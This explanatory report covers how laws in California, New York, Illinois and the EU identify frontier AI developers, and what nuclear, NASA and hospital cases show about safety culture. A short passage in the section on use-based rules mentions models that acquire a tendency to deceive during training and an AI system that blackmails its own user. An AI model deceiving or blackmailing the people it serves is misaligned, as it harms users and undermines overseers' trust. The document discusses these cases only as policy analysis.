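# Governing frontier AI developers: safety culture, practice and expertise inside the leading companies

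## Frontier developers and how the law identifies them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A handful of companies build it. Their staff decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it, who may use it inside the company and when to sell it, and they make many of these decisions before anyone outside has seen the model. These companies are part of a much larger field that includes smaller developers, developers who publish their models for anyone to download, contractors, businesses that deploy AI, and users.

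People who want AI governed well have limited money, staff and political attention, so they must choose where to direct them. They can concentrate on the few leading developers and try to improve how those companies handle danger, make decisions, hire and secure their systems. Or they can spread the effort over the whole field, because serious harm may come from the model of a company outside the leading group or from a use that no developer foresaw. Either way, someone must first define which companies count as leading. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each written a definition, and these definitions cover different sets of companies.

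### From training run to release

Developers begin training a large model with pretraining, in which they run a neural network over a huge body of text and other data and adjust its numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The figure that matters most in American law is 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of that size takes about 8,000 chip-years, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips.

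Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and strengthens the behaviour that led to successful ones. Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guide someone through making a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether users can get round its safeguards. During this time, the developer may already be using the model for its own coding and experiments. This use, called internal deployment, can start well before a release or go on without one.

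A company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access through an app or a programming interface (an API). It can then still watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

As of late 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek is among the best-known Chinese ones. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier firms and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Dean Ball joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Much of what follows discusses their argument about how to single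 out these firms.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers began publishing both voluntarily. When California's legislature passed SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, it found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The act uses the term "frontier AI framework", which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

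### Models, uses and companies

A legislature can attach rules to a model, a use or a company. Under model-based regulation, duties apply when a model has some property, such as a certain amount of training compute. Under use-based regulation, they apply when someone uses AI for a certain purpose, such as screening job applicants, regardless of who built the model. Under entity-based regulation, they apply when a company has some feature, such as a certain size or research budget, and they can extend to everything the company does.

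A rule's trigger determines who it covers, and its content is what they must do. A law can have a model-based trigger, such as having trained a model above a certain size, and content that applies to the whole company, such as requirements for hiring checks or security. Existing American laws take this form, and much of the argument about "model-based" regulation is confused because people don't distinguish the trigger from the content.

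Use-based rules appeal to people who want to leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections, the first of which is that danger can arise in training rather than in use. If a model has picked up a tendency to deceive by the time it is sold, the customer who buys access has little ability to notice and may be the person it deceives. A rule on permitted uses therefore makes little sense as a defence against an AI system that blackmails its own user.

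Ball and Ramakrishnan's other reply is about the cost of use-based rules. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all but small business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect someone's access to jobs, credit, insurance and the like. The bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a judge might refuse to read the bill so literally. One loosely drafted bill is also thin evidence that use-based rules must be sprawling, and careful drafting could solve this problem more easily than the one about deception.

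### The argument against training compute

That leaves the model or the company, and the usual way to identify a model has been by its training compute. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an amendment added the condition that this compute cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against this kind of threshold.

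The law often uses proxies, and SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is one. Nobody had shown that a model becomes dangerous at that amount of training compute. The bill's supporters picked the number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, Claude 3 and their contemporaries, assuming that more training compute means more capability. Whether the threshold is a good proxy depends on whether that assumption holds.

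In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It beat other frontier models in mathematics and coding. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in those subjects and almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Coding ability matters here because it carries over to hacking.

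The o1 model also showed that capability depends on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The same weights give better results on many tasks when the developer lets the model run for longer. A threshold on training compute does not account for this. It also misses systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel on parts of one task. Such a system could be more dangerous than a single large model, even though each component falls below the threshold.

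Next comes the trouble of counting. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took roughly 99 percent of the training budget, so a count of pretraining operations was near enough. By mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the disputes that follow:

- Developers use models to generate synthetic training data. Does the compute that produced the data count towards the new model?
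- Training runs fail and restart from a saved checkpoint. Does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it yielded nothing?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute spent on running it become training compute?
- Suppose a covered model discovers a far more efficient architecture, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. Should the successor count as covered because of its ancestry?

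Each of these questions has several reasonable answers. Different states may pick different ones, and a company has every reason to favour the answer that keeps its model below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training practices just to establish whether the law applies, and those audits would not improve safety.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because it covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful at the time of writing. An agency could keep raising the threshold, but each time it would need to know how much worse the threshold had become at identifying frontier models.

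Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should not, for now, replace the proxy with the dangerous property itself, such as a robust tendency to deceive. Their best reason is that if finding such a property in its own model brings a company under regulation, the company does better by not looking. Discouraging companies from looking would be harmful because the public still depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks. The properties are also hardest to measure during training, when they are likely to emerge.

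The last step in their argument concerns what the rules cover as well as what triggers them. Rules confined to the features of each model miss risks that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable algorithm, allowing a foreign state to steal it and train its own system. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to check its decisions. It might also hold one model that is a very capable autonomous agent but lacks dangerous biological data, and another that is weak but has the data, and the danger would lie in somebody combining them.

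### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative borrows from financial regulation. American regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. But they approve drugs one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because it constantly changes its products and runs them as a continuing service, and because one compromised internal system can damage the others.

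Their sample statute would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and allow that the test could count only spending on compute. They argue that the list of companies spending at this level changes more slowly than the list of leading models, that a legislator without technical training can follow it, and that start-ups would not be covered. They also argue that nobody would have to decide when a fine-tuned or recombined system becomes a "new model", because a covered company could report at intervals on whatever it has found in any of its systems.

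Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a developer might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the $1 billion threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be easy to spot among so few firms. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. They concede that if this happens, entity-based rules will still be necessary at the frontier but will not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for the rest.

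### What speaks for compute

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they let a regulator identify a developer and prepare before its model exists, whereas a regulator can test a model's capabilities only after it has been trained. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this approach suited the years in which scale drove progress. A large pretraining run needs massive quantities of chips and energy, and both are scarce, so a government can find out who is preparing one. It can then use scaling laws, the empirical regularities that link a model's size, data and compute to its performance, to predict roughly what the run will produce.

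Revenue and spending are also harder to know in advance than training compute. A company knows the planned size of its training run when it orders the chips, but it learns its annual revenue only after the year has closed. California's SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other criteria, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets the first criterion fairly well and the others tolerably, at least while pretraining accounts for most of the compute.

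The o1-mini example shows that compute is a poor way to decide which *models* are dangerous, but not that it is a poor way to decide which *companies* are at the frontier. OpenAI, which made o1-mini, also trained far larger models. A law that imposed organisation-wide duties on any developer that had trained one model above a compute threshold would therefore have covered OpenAI, whatever the size of o1-mini. Such a law would miss only a developer that reached the frontier using small training runs alone, whether through better algorithms or by learning from other companies' models.

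A spending test also creates disputes over counting, such as whether a chip purchase counts in full in the year of purchase or over the chip's working life, and what share of a search company's engineers work on "covered" research. The sample definition depends on whether the research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of something like human-level reasoning, which also invites litigation. A company that trained a very powerful model two years ago and has since cut its research budget would no longer meet the test, even though it still holds the weights.

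On balance, Ball and Ramakrishnan have the stronger argument about what the rules should cover. The risks they describe in security, staffing and internal use are real, and rules confined to a model's features cannot address them. The arguments about what should trigger the rules are more evenly matched than their paper suggests. They themselves call a compute trigger combined with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step, and American legislators took that approach.

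### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a foundation model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce a general range of output and be adaptable to many tasks, so a model built only to forecast the weather would not qualify, however large. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and comply with it; the others have lighter duties.

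The wording in AGORA's copy has several consequences that summaries tend to leave out:

- Coverage starts with the training run, because the definition extends to someone who "intends to use" enough compute. A company that never releases its model is still a frontier developer.
- All revenue counts, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI. An oil company that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer from the start.
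- Affiliates are companies under common control. A small laboratory that a rich parent controls counts as large, and one with rich minority investors who lack control does not.
- Compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10²⁶, so a developer cannot stay under the line by moving work from pretraining to post-training. The definition makes no mention of synthetic data or failed runs, which leaves those disputes on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list open.

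New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) arrived at nearly the same definition after starting with a different one. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version the governor first signed covered models above 10²⁶ operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An early bill text from the New York State Senate defines knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. To be a "large developer", a company had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute in total.

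The legislature then amended the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the test for a large developer changed from compute to revenue, using California's figure of $500 million. The definitions now in the statute, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027 and follow California's almost word for word. They no longer include the distillation clause.

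New York's law still differs from California's. Its definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which makes it harder to divide a training run among cooperating companies; California's list of definitions has no such entry. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts the state's Empire AI consortium, as well as accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, but the text also covers a company that trains a model there solely for its own use. More importantly,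 the firm correctly notes that businesses which only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers.

Illinois enacted SB 315 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and, like New York's law, defines "person" to include a group acting in concert. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027 and publish a framework from January 2028. Crowell & Moring read all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever it is based, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

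The EU AI Act comes closer to pure model-based regulation. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and a stricter set for those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators assess with technical tools and methods. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the act's explanation that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The legal standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and compute serves only as evidence. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the law presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute, a tenth of the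 American figure. The developer may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, and the Commission may also place a model in the stricter class on its own initiative.

This classification does not depend on revenue. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that. A model that a company keeps for its own research is therefore not covered by the European rules, though the American ones still apply.

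### Four firms put to the test

Four invented companies show what these differences amount to.

The incumbent has revenues of $80 billion, has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, sells it worldwide and spends $15 billion a year on AI research. The laboratory is independent, has raised a great deal of money and earns $30 million a year. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but has not released it, and it spends $2 billion a year on research, half of it on compute. The European developer publishes open-weight models, the largest trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has revenues of $400 million and a research budget of $600 million. The distiller has revenues of $50 million and a research budget of $60 million. It paid for access to the incumbent's model, collected the answers and trained a small model on them with 10²⁴ FLOP, using compute that cost $8 million.

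| Firm | California, New York, Illinois | EU stricter class (systemic risk) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Large frontier developer | Presumed in | Covered |
| Laboratory | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Out until it places the model on the EU market, then presumed in | Covered |
| European developer | Not covered | Presumed in; may contest | Not covered |
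| Distiller | Not covered | No presumption; the Commission could designate the model | Not covered |

The laboratory is the awkward case for the American laws, because its model is as large as any in this group except the incumbent's, yet it has no legal duty to publish a safety framework because it sells almost nothing. The first version of New York's law would have treated it as a large developer, since it had spent well over $100 million on compute, but the amendment exempted it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. This is the clearest practical advantage of their trigger over a revenue threshold, since spending tracks how ambitious a developer is rather than how much it has sold. It is uncertain how many such laboratories will exist. A developer that starts to sell a frontier model may quickly pass the $500 million revenue threshold, and one controlled by a larger group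 already exceeds it.

Whether the European developer counts as a frontier developer depends almost entirely on whether the European or the American threshold is applied. Publishing a model's weights does not change its compute count. If the developer's next model passes 10²⁶ FLOP, it will also become a frontier developer in the three American states, though its present revenues are too low to make it a large one.

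Almost none of these rules apply to the distiller. Buying access to a frontier model does not make a company a frontier developer, and the distiller's own training run used only a hundredth of the compute in the American threshold and a tenth of that in the European one. The distillation clause in the first version of New York's law would not have covered the distiller either. The company's model, at $8 million of compute, would have counted as a frontier model, but the clause applied only to "large developers", and it had not spent the $100 million needed to be one. In Europe the lighter set of rules may still apply. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the Commission's guidelines to mean that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model remains a general-purpose model if the larger one met the test.

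If the incumbent does the distilling instead, the company remains covered everywhere. But a small model trained from scratch on the large one's answers is not a "frontier model" under the American definitions, so the duty to report on each new frontier model does not apply to it. If the engineers made the small model by cutting down the large one and retraining what was left, a regulator could argue that they had modified "a preceding foundation model" and that the original compute counts. The o1-mini problem therefore remains under the hybrid laws, but it is milder because the company's wider duties continue.

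Whether it matters that distillers escape the definition depends on how dangerous models behind the frontier become. California's legislators left that question open in the act, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

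## What safety culture is, and whether it can be changed

One way to make the leading AI developers safer from the inside may be to change their safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule settles the matter. The idea comes from the nuclear industry. Some of the best evidence on whether safety culture can be changed deliberately comes from hospitals, where a programme to reduce infections was very successful in Michigan but later seemed to have almost no additional effect in England.

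### Chernobyl and the definition

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) used the term "safety culture" in its report on the meeting, and the term caught on before anyone had defined it. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, as an overriding priority, the attention that their significance warrants.

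Safety culture covers what managers set up as well as what staff think. Managers have to assign responsibilities clearly, hire enough people to do the work without rushing, and avoid bonuses that reward output at the expense of safety. Staff have to question what they are doing, work carefully and tell each other what they find.

Other industries define the term differently. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several definitions and says that none is universal. One, from the Confederation of British Industry in 1990, is "the way we do things around here". By that definition every organisation has a safety culture, even if it is a very bad one. By INSAG's definition, an organisation has a safety culture only if it gives safety the attention it deserves. The accusation that a company "lacks a safety culture" therefore makes sense under INSAG's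 definition but not under the Confederation's.

Later revisions to the Chernobyl inquiry's findings are a reason to use the term "safety culture" with care. In 1986 the Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely, and INSAG found their account plausible. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) withdrew several of the charges after INSAG had seen two further Soviet reports. For instance, the operators had not broken a ban on running the reactor at low power, because there was no such ban.

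The reactor also had a serious design fault. Control rods absorb neutrons, which slows the reaction, but most of the rods at Chernobyl had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. This effect was discovered at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody corrected the fault. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused that accident.

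INSAG still criticised the operators, who could not reach the planned 700 megawatts and decided on the spot to run the test at 200. But it now also found poor safety culture among the designers, manufacturers and regulators. So INSAG kept its diagnosis although much of the evidence had changed. The diagnosis may well be right, and the neglected warnings from Ignalina and Leningrad support it. But investigators who already know that an accident happened can fit "poor safety culture" to almost any set of facts. The term is more useful when someone specifies in advance which behaviour would count as good or bad.

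### Rules, surveys and public statements

Safety culture is different from compliance, because a workforce can follow every rule and still treat danger lightly. Before the Chernobyl test, the operators switched off the emergency cooling system, as the test schedule required and the chief engineer had approved. But they left it off for longer than they needed to while the reactor ran at half power, and apparently nobody was uneasy about this. INSAG believes that having the system off had no effect on the accident, but still counts the episode as a sign of poor safety culture.

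Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety. Researchers like it because it gives them a number to compare across sites and years. But the answers depend on whether staff trust the promise of anonymity and on what they can compare their workplace with. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports observations of 19 English intensive care units whose habits differed a good deal, though most of the staff the researchers met believed their own unit was typical. Similarly, INSAG predicted that everyone at nuclear plants who read its description of a good safety culture would reply that they already did all this.

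Public statements alone are even weaker evidence. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's method, which is to look for places where people's visible behaviour conflicts with stated policies and vision statements, and then find out what drives it. The questions in INSAG's 1991 report for the IAEA suit this method well. Do staff follow the procedure when a quicker one is available? Do they stop and think when something unforeseen happens? Do managers consider a candidate's attitude to safety before promoting them? How do managers talk about a restart that safety work has delayed?

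An outsider with access could answer some of these questions from records and the rest from interviews. The IAEA has since built a model around such behavioural indicators (World Nuclear News, *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*). For AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists safety culture among the slower-changing things that auditors should examine periodically and in depth.

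### Reason's components and the scale from pathological to generative

In the 1990s the British psychologist James Reason broke safety culture into parts. He thought that the aim was an *informed* culture, in which the people who run a system know its current weaknesses. At Chernobyl, the operators would have known about the Leningrad accident. An organisation gets there, in Reason's account, by having four other qualities:

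- **Reporting.** Staff report their own mistakes and near misses. INSAG praises plants where people have begun to record even errors with no apparent consequences.
- **Just.** Managers do not punish honest mistakes, they do punish gross negligence, and staff know where the line runs. INSAG calls the balance delicate, because people who fear punishment hide their errors.
- **Flexible.** When danger is close, authority passes to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank. A nurse can halt a senior doctor who is about to skip a sterile drape.
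- **Learning.** The organisation changes something after a warning. The reactor's designers would have altered the control rods in 1983.

The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, from "pathological" through "bureaucratic" to "generative". In a pathological organisation, people bury bad news. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes such a case at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would greatly reduce the value of the bank's bonds. It then changed the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

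A bureaucratic bank would have sent the test result to the correct committee and waited for the next scheduled review. A generative bank would have thanked whoever ran the test, reduced its exposure and asked which other tests it had neglected. Later writers added intermediate levels to the scale, and some companies now use it to grade themselves. A single grade can mislead because a bank may be careful about fraud while deliberately ignoring interest rate risk.

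### Whether good management can be enough

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and her colleagues began to study organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of mind that such organisations share, above all a "preoccupation with failure". Kroll and colleagues summarise the findings. Staff treat small irregularities as information about the state of the system. Managers value and reward maintenance as well as new work. Many people are responsible for noticing danger, but everyone knows who makes the decisions. People check each other's work, and after a failure they try to improve the system before looking for someone to blame.

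The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to intervene. He concluded that such a system will eventually have a serious accident, even if every component works and every operator follows the manual. Extra safeguards offer only limited help, he argued, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow advised giving up the worst of these technologies.

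The two schools agree that failures will keep happening. They disagree about whether vigilance can stop small failures from growing into disasters, and accident records are a poor way to find out. An organisation with a 10 percent risk of disaster each year has a 4 percent chance of going thirty years without one (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance is 74 percent. Thirty years without a disaster is therefore decent evidence against an annual risk of 10 percent, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 percent.

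Individual accidents do not settle the matter either, partly because accounts of them differ. Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as the kind of accident Perrow described, in which investigators found no failed component and no departure from procedure. But INSAG's 1992 report for the IAEA found that the operators broke a rule on the position of the control rods and made unapproved changes to the test. The rods also had a fault that people elsewhere in the industry already knew about. On INSAG's evidence, Chernobyl looks more like a failure to pass on and act on warnings, which is what the high-reliability school would have predicted. Perrow could fairly have answered that every large organisation has many warnings, and that people can identify the one that mattered only in hindsight.

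### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's history is hard to reconcile with the belief that a determined organisation can repair its culture. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in the cold in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of the launch decision for years and rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly gambled with lives.

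Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, they came to accept some damage, and then a little more. Each judgement seemed reasonable compared with the one before, and people stopped comparing the damage with the original design, which allowed for none. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

A few engineers repeatedly objected to a launch in such cold weather. According to Kroll and colleagues, pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping it. In Reason's terms, the reporting worked but led to no action. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to dissent is not enough without protected channels, standing and some real power over the decision.

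NASA reorganised its safety work after the *Challenger* accident. Seventeen years later, in February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and managers had begun to regard it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The official investigation board concluded that NASA's culture was as much to blame for the accident as the foam was, and the board itself drew the parallel with *Challenger*.

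Few organisations have had better reasons to change than NASA. It had been through a presidential inquiry, its staff all knew what had happened, and Vaughan had published her explanation of the first accident in 1996. The second accident is strong evidence that a disaster, an inquiry and a reorganisation can leave old habits in place. It does not prove that culture cannot change, because the pressures of budget and schedule never went away, and better habits may have prevented other accidents, which nobody can count.

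### Surveys and injuries

Inquiries start from an accident, so they cannot show how many organisations have the same faults but no accident. To find that out, researchers need to compare many workplaces, including those without accidents. Christian and colleagues in 2009, and Beus and colleagues in 2010, each pooled studies that compared survey scores for safety climate with injury records, and both found that a better climate was associated with fewer injuries. Among the factors that Christian and colleagues examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest link to accidents.

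Beus and colleagues also compared studies that counted injuries before the safety climate survey with studies that counted them afterward. Past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. This makes sense, because someone who has just watched a colleague get hurt will give the employer worse marks. A simple correlation between climate and injuries therefore exaggerates how much a good climate protects people.

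These results are also hard to apply to catastrophes, because most of the injuries in such studies are everyday ones, like falls and cuts. A company can be very good at preventing falls and still miss a fault that destroys the plant.

### The Michigan programme

Experiments are better evidence than correlations, and the most famous attempt at one took place in American hospitals. Doctors often place a tube called a central line in a large vein of a very ill patient, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) put deaths from these infections in American intensive care units at up to 28,000 a year. They tried to reduce the infections in 103 units, nearly all of them in Michigan.

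Clinicians had to follow five practices whose value was already well established: washing their hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needed. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work. Staff kept the supplies together on one cart and went through a checklist. If someone skipped a step, a colleague stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. The teams received regular figures on their own infections. The organisers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives and asked them to stock chlorhexidine. At the same time, the units adopted a separate programme to improve their safety culture.

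The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there. In a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and teaching status, the final rate was 0.34 times the starting rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50), a fall of about two thirds.

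Pronovost and colleagues acknowledged that they had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. They also lacked baseline figures from 48 of the 103 units, most of which had begun straight away. The 53 units with unbroken records improved even more than the rest, so the missing data probably do not explain the result. A bigger problem for judging the effect of culture is that nobody tested the components separately, so the improvement might have come from the culture programme, or from chlorhexidine and the right to stop a colleague.

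Later studies with comparison groups suggest that the package as a whole had an effect. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe a randomised trial outside Michigan in which infections fell faster in the hospitals that used the programme. In another study, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Michigan hospitals than at 364 others nearby, although deaths within 30 days did not. A similar programme in 192 Spanish units halved the risk of infection in 18 months, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*.

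### The English attempt to repeat it

A government agency, the National Patient Safety Agency, ran an English version called Matching Michigan from April 2009 to March 2011. More than 200 intensive care units joined in four groups at different times, so the units still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started. This design is considerably better than Michigan's.

The first group of adult units began with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, less than half the Michigan starting rate. By the end, the rate across 215 adult units was 1.48, which was 60 percent lower and close to the Michigan rate of 1.4 that the programme aimed to match.

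The comparison cast doubt on whether the programme had caused the fall. Units still waiting to join improved as fast as units already in the programme, and each new group started at roughly the infection rate the previous group had reached. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace. The most likely explanation, as Bion, Richardson and colleagues concluded in *‘Matching Michigan’* (2012), was a wider improvement across the health service. Even the size of the fall is uncertain, because units differed substantially in how they detected and reported infections, as *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* points out.

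Dixon-Woods and colleagues had meanwhile spent about 910 hours observing on the wards and interviewed 98 staff. They concluded that the programme had transformed one of the 17 participating units they visited, boosted existing efforts in five and made little difference in eleven. One co-author, Julian Bion, had helped to lead the programme, so hostility towards it is unlikely to explain these findings.

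The units barely carried out the parts meant to change culture. Only three of the 17 handed out the safety survey. Most struggled to involve executives, and one unit's safety team met only by email. On some units, senior doctors concluded from a low infection count, which was not always accurate, that nothing needed to change. A junior doctor described putting in lines with gloves as the only protection, because one consultant did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected.

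The obvious explanation for why infections had been falling is pressure from the government. It had required hospitals to report one type of dangerous bloodstream infection since 2001 and had given inspectors new powers in 2006. Standard procedures for central lines were already national policy two years before Matching Michigan began, and by 2009 some hospitals could lose income if they failed to comply. Many staff found this pressure harsh, and some saw the new programme as more of the same. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cannot prove that the earlier pressure worked, but they found the recommended practices in wide use on every unit they observed, including two that had never joined the programme.

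The one transformed unit had tried to improve before and failed. When its staff began counting infections properly, they found that the rate was far worse than they had imagined. A young consultant took charge and arranged for a senior nurse to watch each insertion and interrupt if anyone broke sterile technique. He and the other consultants accepted the same rule in front of their juniors. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

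### Whether culture is a tool

Kroll and colleagues warn against attempts like the English agency's. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not by itself produce them. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money for the sake of safety. They also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect once colleagues took the criticism for a formality.

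Much of the English evidence supports them. The agency copied the components of the Michigan programme, but eleven of seventeen units carried on much as before. In the unit that did change, the nurse's objection counted because the consultants had agreed in advance that it would. Kroll and colleagues describe the same difference between an organisation that treats a concern as decisive and one that reargues the point each time.

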